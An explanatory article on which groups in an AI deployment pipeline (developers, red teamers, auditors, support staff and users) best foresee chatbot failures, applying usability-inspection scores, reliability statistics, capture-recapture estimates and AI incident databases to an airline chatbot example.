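# Which people in a deployment pipeline best foresee AI system failures

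## The people involved and how to score their foresight

Foresight of AI failures is the ability to predict how a deployed AI system will go wrong before it does so in real use. Five groups of people could have it: the developers who build the system, the red teamers who try to break it, the auditors who check it against a standard, the support staff who handle complaints about it and the frontline users who rely on it. Each group sees a different part of the system at a different time. A company or regulator that wants early warning has to decide whose predictions to collect and whose to act on. That decision depends partly on evidence and partly on what counts as a good prediction.

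A failure is wrong, unsafe or unintended behaviour by an AI system in real use. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that could lead to an incident, and an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI problems, treats "flaw" as the broadest of these categories, covering problems whether or not they have already hurt someone. For example, an outdated refund page among the documents that an airline's chatbot uses is a flaw. The system fails when it repeats the old rule to a customer who asks about refunds, and an incident occurs if the customer buys a ticket because of that reply and loses money.

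### One chatbot, five groups

The airline's chatbot starts with a model developer, another company that trains a general language model on a very large body of text and sells access to it. The developer's engineers know the training data and the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, but they have never seen the airline's refund rules. Most benchmarks for such models pose a single question and grade a single answer, according to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), and some failures appear only in deployment or over longer periods.

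The airline's own engineers then adapt the model by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to the booking system and choosing the documents it may quote. These downstream developers see nearly everything about the product except the inside of the model. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 of them and surveyed 86 practitioners. Awareness of possible failures was high, but practice lagged behind, especially in the early stages, when a team prepares the project and picks a model. Poor documentation was one obstacle. Employers pay both kinds of developer to make the product work and release it, so they look for failures while they build, mostly through the tests they have thought to write.

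Red teamers usually come in shortly before launch to provoke failures, for instance by coaxing the chatbot into promising a free flight. They see how the system responds to hostile and peculiar requests, but see little of the ordinary customer who is tired and types half a question. Some practitioners define red teaming more broadly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that it should be a joint inquiry into what the organisation did, or neglected to do, that could make the system fail under real conditions, rather than a hunt for clever ways to break the system. Schwartz and colleagues pair red teaming, which identifies real-world failures, with field tests that establish how far those failures extend in regular use.

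Auditors examine the chatbot against a stated standard or claim, such as a privacy law or the airline's assertion that the answers match its published policy. They may do this before launch or at intervals after it. They see the records the company gives them and the results of their own tests, and a failure that the standard does not mention can fall outside their task. Auditors are by definition independent, though companies also employ people to do similar work internally. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes the views of four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. One owned the red-teaming protocols and reported on their health to the leadership. Another chose the areas of concern for a red team that writes large sets of prompt variants. A risk and compliance lead classified the severity of failures that others had reported, which does not require predicting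 them.

Once the chatbot is live, support staff hear about its mistakes from customers. They read messages from many people and can notice when twenty of them ask about the same refund in a week. But they seldom see how the model produced its answer, and they hear only from customers who write in. Their job is to settle each case, and someone else is often responsible for looking for a common cause.

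Frontline users are the last group in the pipeline and by far the largest. A customer sees only one conversation, but is the only person in the pipeline who follows it through to its consequences. Customers aren't paid to look for failures, and most just want an answer to their own question, such as one about their luggage. The groups notice different things partly because they have different access, and partly because incentives and training shape what they look for.

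### Foresight, detection and disclosure

"Catching" a failure can mean foresight, detection or disclosure. Foresight is naming the failure before it occurs in real use. Detection is noticing it once it has begun. Disclosure is making it known outside the group that noticed it. Different people can do each of these, years apart, and a record of one is weak evidence about the others.

A Canadian case shows how far apart the dates of a failure, its acknowledgement and a ruling on it can be. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that a traveller could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found that Moffatt first applied on 17 November 2022, well within the 90 days the chatbot had specified. Airline employees told Moffatt that the company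 did not allow retroactive claims. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". Khan (2024) reports in *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation* that the tribunal released its decision against the airline on 14 February 2024.

A user, Moffatt, detected this failure and disclosed it to the company, and the ruling came a year after the company's admission. Moffatt did not foresee the failure, since a person who expected the answer to be wrong would hardly have relied on it to book. Yet a list of AI failures compiled from rulings and news stories would show the case as one that a user found. Enough such entries would make users look good at foreseeing failures, although the list only records whom the failures harmed first. A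 red teamer who wrote down the same failure six months before launch may not appear in the list at all, because the note stayed in the employer's files.

Obstacles to disclosure also distort the count. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed or which one applied to a given flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Organisations do not, by default, share the reports they receive, so a person who finds a flaw common to several companies' models has to report it to each company. A group may therefore have detected many flaws even if it disclosed few.

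### Thoroughness, validity and effectiveness

The measures that suit this problem come from usability research, the study of how easily people can use software. Testing an interface with real users is slow and expensive, so companies often ask experts to inspect it and list the problems users will have. Researchers in the 1990s wanted to know how good those lists were. Sears (1997), in *Heuristic Walkthroughs*, proposed ways to compare the thoroughness, validity and reliability of inspection methods, and Andre (2000), in *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*, restated the first two in terms of sets. Let P be the set of problems that a group predicts and A the set of problems that turn out to be real. The overlap, P ∩ A, holds the correct predictions, and vertical bars mean "the number of items in". Then:

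thoroughness = |P ∩ A| / |A|

validity = |P ∩ A| / |P|

effectiveness = thoroughness × validity

A prediction that matches a real problem is a hit, and one that matches no real problem is a false alarm. A real problem that the group did not predict is a miss. Thoroughness and validity are called recall and precision in information retrieval. Neither is enough alone, because a tester can score a perfect 1 for thoroughness by predicting every failure imaginable, or for validity by making a single safe prediction. Multiplying the two scores penalises both strategies.

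Suppose the airline's chatbot has 50 distinct failures in its first year. The developers had predicted 40 failures, of which 20 occurred. Users sent 200 distinct complaints, of which 30 described real failures. The rest were misunderstandings, requests for new features or objections to the airline's prices.

| | Items raised | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Thoroughness | Validity | Effectiveness |
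|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Users | 200 | 30 | 170 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Users score higher on thoroughness, and developers score higher on the other two measures. An airline with a large support department might prefer the users' list, since it includes ten more real failures and the staff can sort the rest. A team of four engineers would have to read nearly seven complaints for every real failure and might never finish the list. Multiplying the scores gives coverage and sorting effort equal weight, a convention that can be wrong for a given system. Cockton and Woolrych (2002) observe in *Sale Must End* that missed problems can put an online shop out of business because its customers leave, while people who have already paid for a program tend to struggle on with it.

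The users' score in the table also mixes foresight with detection, because most complaints arrive after the failure they describe. If users warned of only 3 of their 30 hits before the failure first occurred, their thoroughness for foresight is 3/50, or 0.06. The 0.60 is still a fair measure of how much they detect.

### What happened when researchers checked the experts

Andre's own experiment illustrates the method. He first had 20 people use an address-book program in a laboratory and recorded 39 distinct problems they had. Then 30 experts, ten for each of three inspection methods, examined the same program for 75 minutes and listed the problems they expected users to have. In heuristic evaluation, the expert explores freely, guided by a short list of design principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, the expert goes through typical tasks step by step. The third method, the Usability Problem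 Inspector, was Andre's own tool, based on a model of how people plan and carry out actions at a computer. The scores are averages for a single expert.

| Method | Problems listed | Thoroughness | Validity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic evaluation | 15.0 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Cognitive walkthrough | 11.2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Usability Problem Inspector | 11.8 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

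The experts who explored freely produced the longest lists and the worst scores. About half of the problems they predicted affected none of the 20 users. Pooled together, the 30 experts' predictions covered 34 of the 39 real problems, a thoroughness of 0.87, but 62 of the 96 predictions were false alarms, which lowered validity to 0.35. Andre's own tool scored best, which calls for some caution, although it did not differ significantly from the walkthrough on any of the three measures.

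Cockton and Woolrych (2001) found a similar rate of false alarms in *Understanding inspection methods*. They had 99 analysts apply heuristic evaluation to a drawing editor, then designed user tests to probe every problem the analysts had predicted. They found that 65% of the predictions were false. In a later article, they plotted how a team's results change as analysts join one by one. Thoroughness rises and levels off while validity falls, because a single analyst is enough to add a real problem or a false one to the list. Effectiveness peaked at seven analysts and later declined slightly.

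Group size matters a good deal when comparing six red teamers with a million customers. If each person has probability p of finding any given failure, and they work independently, the share that n people find together is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, a formula that Andre used to estimate how many inspectors a project needs. Six red teamers who each find 30% of the failures would together find about 88%. Five hundred users who each find 1% would together find over 99%. The formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, so it overstates both results, but it shows that a large group can find most failures even when each member finds very few.

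Chance differences between teams can also look like differences between roles. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing* (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005) compared 17 leading usability teams that had evaluated one hotel's booking website, eight by expert inspection and nine by testing with users. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups, even though the experts missed 35% of the problems found in user tests and the problems that only experts reported came to 31% of that same total. Of the 145 distinct problems, 54 were each reported by only one team, so two teams using the same technique would also have disagreed a great deal. If a study compares one red team with one auditor and they report different failures, that is little evidence of a general difference between red teamers and auditors.

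None of these studies was about AI. An address book behaves the same way each time, whereas a chatbot can answer one customer correctly and the next wrongly, and its developer may replace the underlying model in between. The studies' scores therefore don't apply to AI systems, but their practice of checking predictions against an independent record still does.

### The list of real failures

Every score above depends on the set A, which nobody can access directly. Andre notes that a researcher could know all the real problems only by deploying the system and collecting data on every user. In *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment*, Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch (2004) list the practical substitutes: helpdesk logs, automatic usage logs, observation, interviews, diaries and user tests.

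A must be compiled independently of the groups being compared. If a researcher instead merges everything the groups reported and calls the result A, each group's predictions all lie inside A, the overlap equals P, and every group's validity is exactly 1. A subtler form of this mistake is a risk in research on AI failures. If A consists of confirmed user complaints, users will score close to 1 for thoroughness by construction. A then also omits failures that no user can see, such as a chatbot that offers worse rebooking options to some customers than to others, and an auditor who predicted such a failure is scored as having raised a false alarm.

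The opposite error is to call a prediction false because nothing has happened yet. Woolrych and colleagues use what they call falsification testing, counting a false alarm only after a test that gave the predicted problem every chance to appear. When analysts claimed that the toolbar buttons in an early version of PowerPoint were too small to tell apart, the researchers gave test users tasks that required those buttons. This method yields trustworthy scores for validity but not for thoroughness, since tasks built around the predictions provide little evidence about problems that no one predicted.

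Scoring predictions about AI systems is further complicated because people act on warnings. If a red teamer predicts that the chatbot will reveal one passenger's booking to another, and the developers repair the flaw before launch, the failure never occurs and anyone simply counting failures would record the warning as a false alarm. The fair test is to run the unrepaired version. Vague predictions cause the opposite problem, because "the chatbot will sometimes be wrong about policy" matches almost any failure. Someone has to decide how specific a match must be, preferably before the failures are known. Even with plain interface problems, matching took Musgrove a great deal of work, as she reduced some 600 reports to the 145 distinct problems.

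### Severity, lead time and probability

Simple counts give a misspelt greeting the same weight as a leaked passport number. To correct this, Andre replaces the counts in the thoroughness formula with severity weights, so a group's score is the total severity of the real problems it predicted divided by the total severity of all real problems. Suppose 5 of the chatbot's 50 failures are severe and weigh 10 points each, and the other 45 weigh 1 point each, for a total of 95. If the developers' 20 hits include four severe failures, their hits total 56 points and their weighted thoroughness is 0.59. If the users' 30 hits include one severe failure, their hits total 39 points and their weighted thoroughness is 0.41, so the developers now lead on thoroughness too.

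The weights need to be chosen carefully. In Andre's study, two raters who did not know where each problem came from rated the severity of every problem on a four-point scale. The real problems averaged 2.10 and the false alarms 2.23, which was not a significant difference, so a high severity rating did not indicate that a problem would trouble anyone. Weighting each problem by how many users encountered it was more informative. It raised the score of experts using Andre's tool from 0.23 to 0.44, but that of experts using heuristic evaluation only from 0.18 to 0.22.

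Lead time is the interval between a warning and the failure it concerns. If a red teamer warns about the refund rule on 1 March and the first customer receives the wrong answer on 10 June, the lead time is 101 days. A customer who complains on 12 June has a lead time of minus two days, so the complaint counts as detection, though it can still help prevent the next customer from getting the same wrong answer. Lead time is of little use without a minimum standard of specificity, because the vaguest warnings are also the easiest to give early.

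Some people attach probabilities to their predictions, and for these the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For N yes-or-no predictions, with p the stated probability and o equal to 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it did not, the score is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

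A lower Brier score is better. A tester who gives three possible failures probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and sees only the first occur, scores (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.14. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The score rewards people who know how sure to be, which a list of predictions without probabilities cannot show. It omits failures that nobody listed, because they have no stated probability to compare with the outcome, so a group can have an excellent Brier score and poor thoroughness.

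No published study appears to have scored developers, red teamers, auditors, support staff and users against the same set of failures. Gao and colleagues compared the concerns of downstream developers with 874 recorded incidents, but this covers only one group, and the developers described their worries about AI products in general. A full comparison would need dated predictions from all five groups about one product, sealed before launch, and a record of its failures that no single group had compiled alone.

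## Why a person's position affects which failures they see

Even without that comparison, probability theory and economics give reasons to expect the five groups to find different failures. A person's position determines how many and what kinds of uses of the system they see, and affects what they know about the people who rely on its answers. Pressure from an employer can keep someone from reporting a failure they have seen, but that is a separate problem of disclosure.

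### How many uses each group sees

Suppose that a failure occurs in a fraction p of all uses, independently each time. The formula for group size applies here too, with uses in place of people, so someone who sees m uses has this probability of meeting the failure at least once:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

A chatbot used by airlines around the world might give a wrong rule about wheelchair batteries in 1 of every 100,000 uses.

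| Who | Uses seen | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who asks ten questions | 10 | 0.01% |
| Developer who tests typical prompts before launch | 10,000 | 9.5% |
| Travel agent who asks 200 questions every working day for a year | 50,000 | 39% |
| All users together, in one day | 10,000,000 | Almost 100% |

The developer would need to test about 300,000 typical prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Users encounter it about 100 times on the first day, but about 100 different people each see one wrong answer. They may not recognise it as wrong, and they have no way of knowing about the other cases. Even the travel agent has only a 9% chance of seeing the failure twice in a year. If one in 20 affected users complains, support staff receive about five complaints a day, which may be enough for someone to notice a pattern.

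A test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system has no rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how weak in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, assuming that failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After a period t₀ without a failure, the probability of a further period t without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer can therefore give only even odds that the program will run without failure for as long again as it already has. If the same formula applies to uses instead of hours, a chatbot that has handled 10,000 prompts without a failure has about a 0.1% chance of getting through its first 10 million uses without one.

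Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that developers usually don't start from complete ignorance, because they have some experience of similar systems. But that experience has to be very strong to make a difference. In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more. For a typical choice of starting beliefs, the observer must have thought before the test that the program had a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failing. Developers who feel sure that a rare failure will not happen are relying mostly on what they believed before they tested.

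More testing helps, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults tend to appear early, so the faults that remain are rarer, and removing one improves the program less.

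Developers of language models can get around part of this problem by measuring how close a model came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the probability that each test query would produce a chosen behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. They used this trend to forecast whether undesirable behaviours would emerge across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The chatbot's 10 million daily uses exceed the developer's 10,000 prompts by the same factor. A customer who sees one answer to one question can't make such a forecast. However, the developer has to choose which behaviour to look for, so the method doesn't help with a battery rule that nobody thought to check.

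The exposure formula also assumes that every user is equally likely to encounter the failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that reliability varies considerably between users, and that tests in one environment don't reliably predict it in another. Suppose only 1 question in 1,000 concerns wheelchair batteries, and the chatbot answers 1 in 100 of those wrongly. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000. But a wheelchair user who asks ten such questions has a 9.6% chance of getting a wrong answer, about the same chance the developer had of seeing one in 10,000 typical prompts.

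### Searching on purpose

A red teamer who suspects a problem with wheelchair batteries can ask the airline's chatbot 100 questions about them and have a 63% chance of finding the failure. With 100 typical prompts, the chance would be 0.1%. The suspicion makes the red teamer more than 600 times as likely to find this failure, but the red teamer learns nothing about other topics, such as the rules for pets, or about how many customers the failure will affect. That number depends on how often people ask about batteries, which someone at the airline could find out from the chatbot's logs.

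Testers who deliberately search for flaws can find many and still prevent few failures, because some flaws cause far more failures than others. The classic data come from a 1984 study in which Ed Adams examined every failure report over several years for nine of IBM's most widely used software products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his figures, grouped by the average time a user would run the software before encountering each fault.

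| Average years of use before the fault appears | Share of faults fixed | Share of the failures a typical user would meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or 1,580 | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 500 or 158 | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 50 or 15.8 | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 5 or 1.58 | 1.4% | 53.7% |

The proportions were nearly the same for all nine products. Most of the faults were so rare that hardly any user would ever meet them, and 1.4% of the faults caused more than half of the failures. If a tester is equally likely to find any fault, about three in five of the faults they find will belong to the top row.

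Cobb and Mills used these figures to argue that testers should draw tests at random in proportion to expected use (usage testing) rather than try to exercise every path through the program (coverage testing). They calculated that usage testing is 21 times more effective at lengthening the time between failures. But they were promoting a development method built on usage testing, and their calculation counts every failure as equally bad. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use will still affect someone about once a year if 5,000 people use the program continuously, and that matters a good deal if the fault reveals a passport number.

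Usage testing also ignores anything the tester knows about where faults are likely to be. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) describes a long dispute over this among software testers. Supporters of usage testing point out that its chance of finding a fault is proportional to how often the fault causes failures. Critics reply that it can be very inefficient, since a designer who suspects a particular component could test that component directly.

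In an AI pipeline, red teamers search for specific kinds of failure, while users test the system unintentionally by using it. Complaints probably concern mostly frequent failures that customers can recognise, and red-team reports mostly failures that somebody suspected. Adams's percentages may not apply to AI, because he counted faults that programmers could locate and repair, whereas a wrong answer from a language model often has no single cause that an engineer can remove. It is also unclear whether AI failures vary as much in frequency as IBM's did.

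Another of Adams's findings may carry over more easily. He traced each failure to its origin, and Cobb and Mills report that in most cases someone had introduced the cause while trying to fix another failure. Tests run before a repair are poor evidence about the repaired system. If the developers rewrite the chatbot's instructions to correct the battery rule and this damages its answers about medical equipment, the original red team will not have reported the new failure, and a customer may be the first to encounter it.

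### Knowledge of particular circumstances

A red teamer needs a reason to ask about wheelchair batteries. People who fly with powered wheelchairs have an obvious one, and so do check-in staff. Economists have written a good deal about this kind of local knowledge and why central offices find it hard to obtain.

Hayek (1945) argued against the central planning of economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He accepted that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but he thought that nearly everyone has an advantage over everyone else in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half empty. Hayek argued that such knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that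 differ in ways that may matter for a decision. Similarly, a monthly report that the chatbot handled 40,000 baggage questions doesn't show the developers that some came from people who could be stranded without a wheelchair.

Hayek's argument implies that developers and auditors, however expert, will not know many of the circumstances in which a system could fail, but it doesn't imply that users can predict the failures. He was mainly writing about how people adapt to changes as they happen, which is closer to detection than to foresight. He also said that the "man on the spot" can't decide from local knowledge alone and needs some information about the wider system. In a market, prices provide this. If tin becomes scarce, most of its users will economise because it costs more, without knowing why it does. Customers have no similar signal when 99 other people receive the same wrong answer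 on the same day.

A company could try to collect this local knowledge, but transferring it can be expensive. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expenditure needed to transfer it to a specified place in a form that a given person can use. Information may be sticky because the recipient lacks the background to understand it, because there is too much of it, or because it is tacit, meaning that its owner can use it but can't put it into words. Swimmers, for example, probably don't know that they stay afloat partly by never completely emptying their lungs.

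Information about how a product is used is especially hard to transfer when the goal is to foresee failures. Von Hippel wrote that to anticipate every problem a new aircraft might have in service, its developers would have to bring a very large amount of information about the conditions of use into the laboratory, because they don't know in advance which part of it matters. He quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying a gravity wave detector. The crucial detail might be that the technician always weighs down the glued parts with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*, and it might not occur to anyone to mention this.

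Von Hippel's evidence includes his study with Marcie Tyre of 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards. The engineers who designed a machine typically visited the factory to watch it malfunction and run tests, then drove two or three hours back to their laboratory to analyse the results. The work moved between factory and laboratory about twice per failure on average, and up to seven times. No single item of information from the factory was very hard to transfer, but the engineers couldn't tell which items they needed until they had worked on the problem there.

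The study examined failures that had already occurred. It shows that developers often lacked information that was available in the factory, but not that the factory's workers had predicted the failures or could have done so if asked. The engineers also needed equipment and expertise that only the laboratory had. A questionnaire probably wouldn't help much, because tacit knowledge is hard to put into words. A traveller who knows from long experience how to get a wheelchair onto a plane may be unable to list the ways a chatbot could get this wrong, yet recognise a bad answer immediately.

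Taking the product to the people who have the information can be easier than getting the information to the developers. Von Hippel describes a Danish bakery that was developing a frozen cake for a British retail chain, for a kind of social gathering that Danes don't hold. The bakery sent samples, the retailer baked and tasted them, and after three months and five revised versions the cake satisfied the customer. A trial release of a chatbot to a few hundred travellers works similarly. Strictly speaking, the developers detect the failures rather than foresee them, but they do so before everyone else is exposed.

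Some users should be more valuable in such a trial than others. Von Hippel also described lead users, people who have a need months or years before most of the market and stand to gain a lot from a solution. Someone who already plans every trip through a chatbot will run into problems that ordinary travellers won't meet until they do the same. This is a reason to expect lead users to detect failures early, and perhaps to foresee how a system will fail once other people adopt it, but not to expect either from a random sample of customers. Lead users may also be unusually skilled at avoiding mistakes that beginners make.

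### Combining people who miss different things

If each group has its own blind spots, the best single group may be less useful than two weaker groups together. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues put this into mathematical form. Let a be the probability that tester A misses a particular failure, and b the probability that tester B misses it. Both numbers vary from one failure to the next. If A and B work separately, the probability that both miss a given failure is ab, and averaging this over all failures gives:

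P(both miss) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)

The last term is the covariance of the two miss rates. It is positive if the failures that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Two testers with identical abilities always have a covariance of zero or more, and it is zero only if all failures are equally hard for them.

Suppose hostile requests and unusual personal circumstances cause failures equally often. Tester A is a red teamer and tester B is an experienced traveller.

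| | Hostile requests | Unusual circumstances | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B finds | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Two testers like A find | 99% | 19% | 59% |
| A and B together find | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Every tester misses half of the failures on average, so the product of the average miss rates is 0.25 for both pairs. Adding the covariance gives the share of failures that both testers miss, which is 0.25 + 0.16, or 41%, for two testers like A and 0.25 − 0.16, or 9%, for A and B. If all failures were equally difficult, two testers who each missed half of them would be expected to miss 25% together.

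For the same reason, the formula for group size can greatly overestimate how many failures a group will find. It gave 88% for six red teamers who each find 30% of the failures. But if all six search the same third of the failures, and each finds 90% of that third and none of the rest, each still finds 30% overall. Together they find only 33%, and hiring more red teamers like them would not raise that figure.

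Littlewood and colleagues tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with railway signalling software. The experimenters had recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test the program by running it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each student examined two simulated programs, each with eight planted faults that either method could reveal. The students worked alone, and Littlewood and colleagues used their individual miss rates to calculate the expected number of faults a pair would miss.

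| Expected share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if covariance were zero | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair was best on both programs, even though the checkers were better than the testers on average. In Program 2, the two methods had opposite strengths on several faults. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another. In Program 1, the mixed pair did best even though the covariance was slightly positive. The experiment used only sixteen planted faults and a group of students, so it is limited evidence about professional work, but it does show that people can miss different faults simply because they have learned different methods.

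Combining different methods doesn't always catch more faults than repeating one. Littlewood and colleagues recalculated their results for an imaginary program in which half of the faults were of a type that suited testers. Two testers would then miss 19.2% of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, despite a negative covariance. A company with a very good red team and a poor auditor could therefore do better to hire a second red team. But if the methods are equally effective alone and when repeated, in the model it is best to spread effort across them as evenly as possible.

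Differences in what people can see affect how a ranking of the five groups can be used. An auditor might find only 10% of a chatbot's failures, all of them cases where it offers worse rebooking options to some customers. If nobody else can see these cases, the auditor adds the full 10%. A second red team that finds half of all failures adds nothing if the first has already found the same half.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

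The overlap between two groups' findings can also provide a rough estimate of how many flaws neither has found. This method, known as capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers tag and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch have tags. A software company can, for example, treat the flaws found by its own team as the first catch and those found by outside bug bounty hunters as the second.

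Suppose that red teamers find 30 flaws in the chatbot and support staff find 20, with 6 flaws on both lists. The support staff found 6 of the red teamers' 30 flaws, or 20%. If they found 20% of all the other flaws too, then their 20 flaws are a fifth of the total:

estimated total = (30 × 20) / 6 = 100

The two groups found 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 56 that nobody has seen. The estimated total of 100 depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 120 with 5 shared flaws and about 86 with 7, so a single disagreement over whether two reports describe the same flaw can change it by 14 or more.

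A larger problem is that the estimate assumes support staff are as likely to find the flaws red teamers found as any other flaws. If red teamers concentrate on hostile requests and support staff hear mainly about refunds, support staff will find a smaller share of the flaws red teamers found than of flaws in general. The overlap between the two groups' findings is then too small, and dividing by it makes the estimate too high. The true total could be well below 100, though it can't be below 44.

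The testers in the earlier example show how large the error can be. If a chatbot had 100 flaws, 50 of each type, the red teamer and the traveller would each find 50, with about 9 in common, and the formula would give a total of 278. They would have found 91 flaws and would believe that 187 remained, when only 9 did. Two red teamers with the same blind spot would also find 50 each, but with 41 in common, so the formula would give a total of 61. They would have found 59 flaws and would believe that only 2 remained, when 41 did.

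## Incident databases: what experts expected and what went wrong

The theory explains why the five groups should find different failures, but not which failures occur. To find out, researchers need a record of real failures that no single group compiled. Outsiders can rarely read companies' internal incident logs, so researchers mostly use public databases of news reports. Two studies have compared one of these databases with the problems experts worried about, and a third has examined who first made incidents public.

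### How an incident enters a database

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in the hope that it would do for AI what shared accident records had done for aviation. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and the editors decide whether to accept it and group all reports of the same event into one entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in March 2025, with between 1 and 58 reports each. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a later total of 1,460.

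Most of the reports are news articles, though contributors also send academic articles, legal filings and social media posts. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and most contributors appear to have read about an incident and passed the article on, rather than seen the system fail themselves. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most active were current or former editors.

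AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works similarly. Members of the public submit cases, editors review them, and most of the material comes from general and trade media. It is the larger of the two collections, and *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) found that it covers most of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. It also includes controversies in which nothing malfunctioned. For example, more than 56,000 South Korean parents opposed AI-powered textbooks.

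Both collections are skewed toward what the news media cover. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC took place in the United States, compared with 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. In the AI Incident Database, six companies (Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise) had deployed the systems involved in about a quarter of incidents. These companies have a great many users, and a journalist is more likely to write about a Tesla that crashes than about a small airline's chatbot that gets a refund rule wrong, so their systems may not fail more often than others.

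Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to a person who will report it. A contributor then has to find the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Biases at each step multiply. Suppose that a wrong refund answer has a 50% chance of passing each filter and a fatal car crash has a 95% chance. The database would include one in 64 of the wrong refund answers but 74% of the crashes, so it would over-represent crashes relative to wrong refund answers by a factor of 47.

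Entries also vary widely in how much harm they represent. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some of the families' children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that the editors could have recorded this as one incident or as one per family. The scandal has a single entry, while many individual car accidents each have their own, so the number of entries does not equal the number of failures or victims.

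### Developers' and researchers' warnings

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the database with warnings that developers themselves had published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Each model can have a model card, a document that describes what the model does and where it may go wrong. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards, and 64,116 of them (14%) had a section on risks.

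Most of those sections contained nothing useful. About 96% were exact duplicates, and in 52,983 cases the developer had left the standard template unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, listed any risks. Together they mentioned risks 37,401 times, which came to 2,863 distinct risks after the researchers removed repetitions. These ranged from very specific risks, such as a bias towards female anime characters, to vague ones, such as "makes mistakes".

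Rao and colleagues took researchers' views from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and real events from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. They compared all three sources using the repository's seven categories. Human coders had already sorted the researchers' risks, and the language model GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents.

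| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 40% together with system safety | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 40% together with discrimination | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
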